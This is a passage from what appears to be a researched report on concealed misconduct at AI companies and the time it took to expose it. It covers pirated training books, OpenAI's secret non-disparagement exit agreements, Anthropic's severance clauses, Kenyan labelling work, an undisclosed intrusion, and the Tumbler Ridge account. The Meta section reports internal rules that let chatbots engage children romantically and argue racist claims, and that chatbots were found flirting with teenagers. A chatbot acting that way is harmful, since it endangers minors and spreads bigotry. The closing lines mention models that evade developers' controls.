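Anthropic's downloads were older than the ones known from Meta's case. Judge William Alsup gave the dates in his *Order on Fair Use*, issued on 23 June 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021 and at least five million books from LibGen that June. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from a site called the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Anthropic knew each time that the copies were pirated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully.

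Later Anthropic became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His team bought millions of printed books, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. But the company kept the pirated copies, including those it had decided not to use for training.

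Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and Alsup ruled ten months later. Anthropic had asked him to decide fair use before a trial, so he had to draw doubtful inferences in the authors' favour. His account may therefore be somewhat harsher than one based on a full trial. But Anthropic did not deny the downloads. It argued that it had needed the copies for training.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, and it covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each before fees, according to The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The trial would have decided how much Anthropic owed, and damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Aparna Sridhar, a lawyer for the company, stressed in a statement reported in Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026)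 that the court had found training on books to be fair use.

### Is the misconduct in the training or in the downloading?

Judge Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's different uses of the books. Training was fair use because its purpose was very different from that of the books. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy. Downloading pirated books for a permanent library was not fair use, and he doubted that any company could show that it needed to pirate books it could have bought. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded in court that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook.

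Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, reached a different result on Meta's downloads. According to the summary in the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he judged the downloading together with the training it served and found both to be fair use. He wrote that the pirate source could matter as a sign of bad faith but did not "move the needle". The disagreement may be partly due to a difference in the facts, because Alsup put great weight on Anthropic's keeping books that it no longer meant to train on. The plaintiffs in Meta's case had also brought little evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books, an argument that Chhabria thought could win in a better-prepared case.

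Meta still faces a claim about uploading pirated books, since BitTorrent users normally send pieces of a file to others while they download it. Meta now argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with a copyright owner on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the defendant, ROSS Intelligence, had used a rival's summaries of legal points to train a search tool. The court counted harm to the market for licensing training data, a harm that Balaji had argued courts should consider and Chhabria had rejected. But it expressly distinguished ROSS's tool, which only returned existing passages, from systems that write new text. The main cases against OpenAI and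 Microsoft were still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

In late 2026, nobody can say with confidence that training a chatbot on copyrighted books breaks US law, so this report does not count training alone as proven misconduct. The case against acquiring and keeping pirated copies is stronger but still unsettled. Alsup rejected Anthropic's defence, but the settlement came before any verdict on infringement, and Meta won on similar downloads. It is well established in both cases that the companies knew the books were pirated and did not tell the public.

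### How long each discovery took

| Conduct | How it became public | Detection lag | Admission lag | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Books3 | Reporter, from public data | About 6 months from Meta's paper | About 5 months | None known |
| OpenAI: YouTube transcripts (alleged) | Staff, through reporters | 13 to 30 months | None known | None known |
| Meta: LibGen | Court filings | About 21 months, if it began in April 2023 | Less than a month | None known |
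| Anthropic: LibGen | Court filings | 38 to 48 months | At most 10 months | Began buying books in 2024, but kept the pirated copies |

The range for YouTube runs from late 2021, the earliest the transcription is likely to have started, to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, by which time it must have happened. For Anthropic, the shorter figure is the time until the lawsuit, and the longer one is the time until Alsup's ruling.

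Lawsuits exposed the best-hidden conduct, but they were slow to start and to produce documents. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books more than three years after it downloaded books from LibGen. Lawsuits also depended on earlier disclosures. Meta had named Books3 in a paper, which gave authors a specific dataset to sue over, and the suit then revealed that Meta had also used a much larger library.

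A settlement can also keep documents from becoming public. Anthropic had given the authors who were suing it a spreadsheet listing the data mixtures used to train several of its models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over the spreadsheet when Alsup ruled, and the settlement cancelled the trial that might have made it public. The public knows roughly how many pirated books Anthropic downloaded but has no full list of the ones it used to train Claude.

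## How did OpenAI's exit agreements become public?

OpenAI gave an exit agreement to nearly every employee who left, but the public didn't learn of the agreements for years. People who signed agreed never to criticise the company and not to reveal that this ban existed. In the spring of 2024, a researcher who had refused to sign said so publicly, and other former employees gave the documents to a reporter. Within a week of the reporter's first article, OpenAI dropped the ban for most former employees.

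### From vested units to a lifelong ban

OpenAI paid its staff partly in salary and partly in Profit Participation Units, which are share-like claims on the company's profits. Many people earned more from units than from salary, according to posts by the reporter Kelsey Piper collected in thezvi's *OpenAI*. Because OpenAI is a private company, employees couldn't sell their units on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises.

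Under a short clause in the papers employees signed when they joined, OpenAI would cancel the units of anyone who left and did not deliver "a general release of claims" within 60 days. This meant vested units, because unvested ones went back to the company anyway. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past events, so even an employee who read the clause closely could have expected to sign nothing more. None of the people Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the clause much thought.

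The "general release" that departing employees received was a much longer contract, which also required them to settle disputes by arbitration, not to interfere with OpenAI's business, not to disparage the company and to keep the agreement itself confidential. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the ban on criticism was lifelong and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Ordinary confidentiality terms protect a company's secrets, but this ban also covered opinions based on public information. On Piper's reading, a former employee might have breached it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor.

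OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox, Piper's news site, reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the clause in the joining papers allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that "we're just doing things by the book". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, concluded from the leaked papers in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone held out. But people who believed the deadline thought they had only a week to find a lawyer and make a decision that could affect millions of dollars.

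One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed. This threat was about as serious as the first, since units he could never sell would be worth very little. OpenAI could also still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. According to Vox, the founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and let it reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero.

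### Why the agreements stayed secret

People who had signed the agreements couldn't warn current employees, who heard vague rumours. Many didn't know the details until they resigned and received the papers. LessWrong user aysja (2024) estimated in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the agreements had silenced hundreds of former employees and kept most other people, including many current staff, from realising it.

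The threat could work even if employees thought OpenAI probably wouldn't carry it out. If a departing employee held units worth $2 million and saw only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel them, refusing to sign would mean an expected loss of $200,000. In return, the employee would keep the right to make criticisms that few people might ever read. Someone with nothing urgent to disclose could easily decide to sign.

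It is also doubtful that the agreement would have held up in court. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, but OpenAI was offering to let people keep what they had already earned. A lawyer quoted in *OpenAI Fallout* thought the contract looked invalid for this reason and because employees who agree to sign a general release don't expect a lifelong ban on criticism. Going by the wording of the joining papers, a departing employee might even have met the requirement to sign a release by using an ordinary one drafted by their own lawyer. But testing either theory meant risking the units, and apparently nobody tried.

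A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Daniel Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. Kokotajlo may not have been the first, because Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and law at OpenAI and left at about the same time, also said that he was under no non-disparagement obligation. Still, if nearly everyone signed, OpenAI had hardly ever had a reason to cancel anyone's vested equity, so we can learn little from its later assurance that it had never done so.

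### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, the researcher who later told the *New York Times* about Microsoft's Bing test in India, had quit OpenAI by 18 April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI that is generally smarter than people). On LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that donors reward him for apparently leaving without signing an exit agreement, and another user asked how much not signing had cost him.

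Kokotajlo answered that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but had taken on no new ones when he left. The equity he gave up would probably have been about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", although he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

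Companies normally offer extra severance pay in return for a signature, so one reader assumed he meant unvested equity, which people lose simply by quitting. The reader later added a correction, saying OpenAI's terms had turned out to be "unusually brutal".

Kokotajlo's remarks came before Piper's first article, which mentions his public confirmation. They revealed that OpenAI had asked him to sign something and that refusing was expensive, but he did not publish the terms. Piper got them from other former employees, who in her words shared the evidence "under a lot of pressure and at significant personal cost". So current or former staff noticed the conduct and a reporter published it. Kokotajlo showed that somebody could refuse and say so openly, but he could do this only because he was prepared to lose the money.

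### One week in May 2024

On 14 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned. Leike's announcement was just "I resigned", and outsiders began to wonder why people who left the company said so little.

Piper published her first article on Friday 17 May, before OpenAI had replied to her request for comment. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality". OpenAI would not say whether it meant to enforce the agreements people had already signed.

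Sam Altman responded on X at about 5 PM Eastern time on Saturday. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) quotes him calling it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, that the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that worried former employees could contact him. Each of them would have to approach him individually about a contract they were not supposed to mention, and some of the people Piper had interviewed were afraid of him.

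On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. It reproduced the most important ones, including the threats about tender offers and papers signed by Altman and other executives. The same day, OpenAI told its staff that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," it told Vox.

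OpenAI sent the memo to former employees on Thursday 23 May. CNBC, which saw it, reported that OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

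### What the documents prove about Altman

A document dated 10 April 2023, from the founding papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, has three signatures, all Altman's. The papers contained the 60-day clause and the wider powers over vested units and tender offers. The signatures show that Altman formally approved OpenAI's power to cancel vested equity 13 months before he said he had not known about such a provision.

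Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the papers. Chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare for them, and Mowshowitz concedes that nobody in Altman's job can read them all. He still didn't believe Altman, because he had asked around and heard that terms like these are so rare and extreme that lawyers would not add them unasked. That is a reasonable argument that someone senior wanted the terms, but it doesn't establish that Altman did.

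The founding papers also do not show that Altman knew how OpenAI used its power over vested units. As Vox describes them, they required a general release, while the ban on criticism was in a separate agreement signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Someone who read only the founding papers could have learned that vested units were at risk without learning that people had to promise never to criticize the company to keep them. This is a limited defense of Altman, however, because his apology was specifically about the equity provision.

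Mowshowitz quotes a different defence of Altman, passed on by Paul Crowley, which holds that Altman is too shrewd to have knowingly chosen terms this bad, because they were practically certain to come out and cause a public outcry. But the terms had stayed out of the news for about five years by then, so a shrewd person could well have expected them to stay hidden.

The evidence against Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is stronger. He and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a letter that plainly told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the papers suggested that Altman did know. They make Altman's denial harder to believe,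 but an email in which he discussed the threats would be much better evidence, and Vox published nothing of that kind. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the founding papers without Altman's knowledge.

Whatever Altman knew, people at OpenAI knew about the threats throughout, because its own representatives were sending them. OpenAI also kept using the terms after it had, by its own account, recognised that they were wrong. According to *OpenAI Fallout*, it claimed to have noticed the problem in February 2024 and to have begun changing the papers in April, yet Lightcap signed an agreement with the old terms as late as 29 April.

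### How long the terms lasted

Kwon told staff that the equity provision had been in place since 2019, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) also dates the pressure to sign to at least 2019. According to aysja, OpenAI had been using the lifelong ban since at least 2017. Both dates could be right, because OpenAI created its for-profit company only in 2019. Before then, it had no equity to threaten to take away, but it may still have asked departing employees for silence.

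Counting from 2019, the detection lag was between 52 and 64 months, depending on when in the year OpenAI introduced the provision. This treats Piper's first article as the exposure, because Kokotajlo's earlier remarks didn't reveal the terms. Counting from those remarks would shorten the lag by a month at most. Altman confirmed the provision on 18 May, so the admission lag was one day. The correction lag was five days if measured to the announcement and six if measured to the memo.

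The terms stayed secret for about five years and ended less than a week after they became public. Piper's documents left OpenAI little room for denial. Current employees, who could expect to face the same terms one day, were angry too, and Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Fixing the problem was also easy for OpenAI, because it only had to give up a threat that it claimed it would never have carried out.

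The correction was incomplete at first. OpenAI had not promised to let people who refused to sign, or who criticised it, take part in tender offers. Its spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address what they had signed. Mowshowitz also doubted that the memo was legally binding, because it was a statement of intent rather than a new contract. The exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, probably left some senior people bound. Mowshowitz thought these might include Dario Amodei, who had left to co-found Anthropic.

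Outsiders couldn't easily check who had been released, because anyone still under the old terms was not allowed to say so. A week after the memo, aysja noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release and proposed a workaround borrowed from internet companies. Some of these companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete the statement if they receive one. Similarly, a person can state that they are under no secret non-disparagement agreement and delete the statement if they sign one. Several LessWrong users posted such statements about themselves. The method works poorly for people who have never made a statement, since they may be bound by a contract or may just not want to discuss their former employer.

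Some people did speak more freely. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned on 14 May, publicly criticised OpenAI's decision-making and accountability on 22 May. In early June, current and former staff published an open letter accusing the company of recklessness.

### Was it normal, and was it legal?

Secrecy agreements are common in technology companies. IT Brew cites a 2018 survey of tens of thousands of workers by the anonymous network TeamBlind, in which more than 15 percent said that a non-disclosure agreement had silenced them. Companies also often pay departing employees extra in return for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI's terms were unusual because departing employees received nothing that they hadn't already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". Piper found similar terms at only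 one other major company, TikTok, but she could have missed companies that kept theirs secret.

A person who writes such agreements for a living contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI, arguing that the company had done mostly standard things. They said employees with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and anyone who signs a contract without a lawyer has only themselves to blame. But they also thought that seven days to sign was unacceptably short, and that OpenAI should not have used a "release of claims" to impose permanent silence.

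The agreements were misconduct by the definition used for these cases, because OpenAI concealed a threat to employees' pay from the people it would later affect. OpenAI has admitted the main facts. Whistleblowers from the company took the question of whether the terms were also illegal to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment and protects people who report violations to it.

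The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) revealed the whistleblowers' complaint on 13 July. The newspaper had seen a seven-page letter to the SEC, dated 1 July, in which their representatives referred to a formal complaint and alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. This charge differs from Piper's because she had shown that former staff could not criticise OpenAI in public, while the SEC's rules concern agreements that discourage people from going to the authorities, as Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* explains.

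By then, OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. The whistleblowers took account of its changes and asked the SEC to investigate the earlier agreements and review the company's current efforts to comply, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). It is unclear whether the SEC ever opened an investigation, so the claim that OpenAI broke the SEC's rules remains an allegation.

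### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees had founded, faced a similar accusation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep the agreements secret. He said he was confident of this from private information he couldn't share. He knew of no threat to take away vested equity.

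Habryka published no document, so readers at first had only his word. Several current Anthropic employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. Another commenter pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's current employees had not seen its exit agreement either. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 gave more useful evidence, replying that they had received no such offer, which suggested that Anthropic did not ask everyone.

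Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed part of the charge. He wrote that the company had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity" but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He acknowledged that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, 15 days after Piper's first article. He added that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point.

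Habryka objected strongly to the word "unclear". He replied that the agreements that he knew of had explicitly forbidden people to mention the non-disparagement clause, and he called the statement a lie "as far as I can tell". McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Habryka pressed him for a plain yes, since McCandlish had neither denied nor confirmed that Anthropic had offered one.

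Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, provided better evidence. He confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a secret non-disparagement clause in exchange for cash when he left in mid-2022, after six months at the company. He had no equity that Anthropic could threaten. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. After the discussion began, he asked to be released, and Anthropic freed him from both the clause and the obligation to keep it secret.

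Severance agreements often make all their terms confidential, mainly to hide the amount paid, so Anthropic may have adopted a lawyer's template without much thought. This would explain the secrecy, but the explicit wording would still be clear.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What people got for signing | They kept units they had already earned | New severance pay, in the known case |
| Who had to decide | Nearly everyone who left, by most accounts | People offered severance, and some staff outside the US |
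| First public evidence | Leaked papers | A claim from private information, then a named former employee |
| Detection lag | 52 to 64 months | About 2 years or more |
| Company's response | Confirmed the provision after 1 day | Confirmed the clauses in the same discussion, but disputed how explicit the secrecy was |
| Correction | Announced after 5 days, with tender offers unresolved | Under way since 1 June 2024, by its own account |

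Anthropic's terms were much less coercive, because someone who refused to sign lost only an offer of new money. But a reader who saw a former employee of either company praise it, or say nothing, could not have known that a contract ruled out criticism. Anthropic kept an exception for mutual agreements, which McCandlish said it would continue to honour.

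## How did reporters obtain internal rules and decisions that companies had kept private?

Kelsey Piper could prove what OpenAI's exit agreements contained because former employees gave her the documents. Other reporters have obtained pay records, a rulebook for chatbots and a draft law in similar ways, and some had no documents and relied on people who agreed to talk if they were not named. Each reporter had to verify the material without revealing who had supplied it.

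### How reporters check a leak

A document preserves the exact words, but it could be a forgery or an old draft that nobody used, so reporters also try to find people who can explain how the company used it. Because those people may misremember or hold a grudge, reporters check their accounts against documents, for example by comparing what workers say they earned with their payslips.

Reporters who have only people as sources look for several who learned of the events separately. If two sources would each get such a story wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in 25. But if both heard the story from the same colleague, the risk stays at about one in five. A phrase such as "two people familiar with the matter" could describe either situation, so readers have to trust that the reporter checked how each source learned of the events.

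Reporters normally ask the company to respond to their findings before publication. If the company confirms a story, it hardly matters who the sources were. But companies often confirm only part of a story. They may accept that a document is genuine but deny that it reflects what they actually do. They may also avoid the question, as OpenAI did about the alleged YouTube transcripts.

The questions also give the company a chance to prepare a defence, or to change its conduct before the public hears about it, as Meta did in August 2025.

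### The workers who labelled abusive text

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to help build a filter for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on 18 January 2023, revealed that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Billy Perrigo had reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who feared for their livelihoods and asked for anonymity.

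Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so the workers received roughly 11 to 16 percent of the fee. Sama answered that the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It declined to say which jobs paid the higher amounts, so the payslips are better evidence than its range. Sama's lower figure of $1.46 was itself under $2, and below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, however, so this comparison doesn't show that the pay was illegal.

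Three of the four workers Perrigo interviewed said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four said that the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

OpenAI confirmed on the day of publication that Sama's workers had contributed to the filter, and it defended the labelling as a necessary step in reducing harmful content. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. The two companies and the workers still disagreed about the conditions.

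In February 2022, as part of a second project, Sama delivered 1,400 images to OpenAI. A billing document listed some as "C4", OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI first confirmed receiving images in several categories, including C4. It later said that it had never wanted such material, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what they contained. Sama said OpenAI had sent extra instructions mentioning "some illegal categories" after the work began. Perrigo's documents show that the images were delivered and how they were labelled, but not who caused the mistake.

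Sama delivered its last labelled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. The company said it had cancelled the work because of the images. The four workers said managers had given them another reason, an earlier TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after that investigation was published, Sama's chief executive wrote to colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The Facebook investigation may therefore have helped to end the arrangement almost a year before another article revealed it. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

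Perrigo later reported that 150 African AI workers voted to form a union in May 2023, and that in July four people who had worked on ChatGPT petitioned Kenya's parliament for an investigation and new legislation. However, Columbia Journalism Review traces a union vote to his Facebook investigation rather than his ChatGPT one. The petition did not itself change the law.

It is doubtful whether OpenAI committed misconduct here. Many people would call the pay exploitative, but the article identified no rule or promise on wages that OpenAI had broken. Deliberately requesting illegal images would be much more serious, but OpenAI denies doing so.

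### The intrusion OpenAI kept to itself

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The *New York Times* revealed this on 4 July 2024 in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people described the incident anonymously and said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

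According to two sources, OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) notes. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

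The second reason is weaker than the first, because OpenAI could check which of its files an intruder had opened, but finding out who a hacker works for is much harder. The company had not involved anyone with the legal powers to investigate. Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical safety programmes, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent such theft. However, the *Times* cited studies from that period, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic, which found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. The stolen details may therefore have had more commercial than military value.

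OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". The newspaper did not quote her as confirming the intrusion, nor OpenAI's head of security, who talked to it about security in general. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The account of the intrusion is credible, because two people gave it, Aschenbrenner had already alluded to a breach on a podcast, and OpenAI had a good opportunity to deny it. But without confirmation, it is formally still an allegation. As in its YouTube report, the *Times* disclosed that it was suing OpenAI.

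Even if every detail is right, this may not have been misconduct. OpenAI did not conceal the intrusion from its employees, whose discussions the hacker had read. If the hacker took no customer data, OpenAI was not hiding a harm to its customers. The complaint is that the public and the authorities had an interest in knowing how well OpenAI guarded its technology. No change in law or disclosure policy can be traced to the article. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee shortly before the article appeared.

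### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. It permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example allowed a bot to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in romantic language, but the rules forbade bots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

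The *Wall Street Journal* had already found Meta's bots flirting and engaging in sexual role-play with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had found suggestive bots that resembled children. Such tests cannot show whether the company permits the behaviour or has failed to prevent it. The document showed that Meta permitted many of the examples, because it described them as acceptable and listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist as having approved the rules.

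Reuters did not reveal where it got the document, but Meta confirmed that it was authentic, which left only the meaning of the rules in dispute. Meta also said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. But the people training the bots had written instructions that contradicted the policy he described. The document itself warned that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A few bad examples may have slipped into a very long document, but if the approvals it listed were real, several departments had either missed or accepted them.

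Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised. These let a bot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if it added that the claim was untrue. Meta declined to release the updated rules, so the public has only its word that the passages about children are gone. Willison (2025) found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because documents like this are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot should behave.

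The next day, Senator Josh Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, complained that Meta had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Meta had actually revised them slightly earlier, when it received Reuters's questions. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their work on Meta (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

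Meta said it had changed its policy. More than a year later, Congress had still not passed an AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had known of the attacker since June 2025, when an automated system flagged conversations in which the attacker described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

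An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the company had banned the account and had considered alerting the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported the confirmation on 20 February, North American time. The details of the staff debate, however, including the warnings to leaders, came from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

In its defence, OpenAI said that it reports users only when there is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that standard. It said it also had to weigh users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Both concerns are legitimate. If reviewers saw 1,000 similar accounts and one of the users went on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone. Judging OpenAI's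 threshold would require the real numbers of such accounts and attacks.

Employees raised their concerns eight months before the attack, so hindsight can't explain those concerns, though it does make the company's decision look worse than it may have seemed in June. Local police already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning about the messages could have changed how police assessed the danger, or it could have told them little they did not already suspect.

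OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the shooting. British Columbia officials say OpenAI met them on 11 February without mentioning the flagged account and asked for a police contact only the next day, according to the news aggregator Particle's *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. This claim is less certain, but if it is accurate, OpenAI's silence at that meeting fits the definition of concealment better than its June decision does, because the company seems to have applied its own rule in June.

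Sam Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reported. In February, Eby had called for a national threshold at which AI companies must report users. The law, rather than each company's leaders, would then determine when a company must report a user, but the proposal does not itself create a legal duty.

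### What happened before and after publication

| Case | Detection lag | Admission lag | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan contractors | About 14 months | Same day for the work, conditions disputed | Work ended about 10 months before exposure |
| OpenAI's 2023 intrusion | 14 to 18 months | None known | None known |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Unknown | Same day | Passages on children removed up to 2 weeks before exposure |
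| Tumbler Ridge account | About 8 months | Same day | Unclear |

The admission lags make the companies look a little quicker to respond than they were. When a reporter asks for comment and prints the company's admission in the first article, the admission and the article have the same date, even though the company may have had days to prepare its answer. Meta's negative correction lag could also mislead readers into thinking the company acted unprompted, when it was responding to Reuters.

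### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal law on AI safety. Politico had obtained the draft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, and cited three people who knew of the lobbying. Anthropic confirmed that the bill was its own. Within a day, critics were reading the full text and arguing about individual clauses.

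Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's Senate Bill 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to intervene, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

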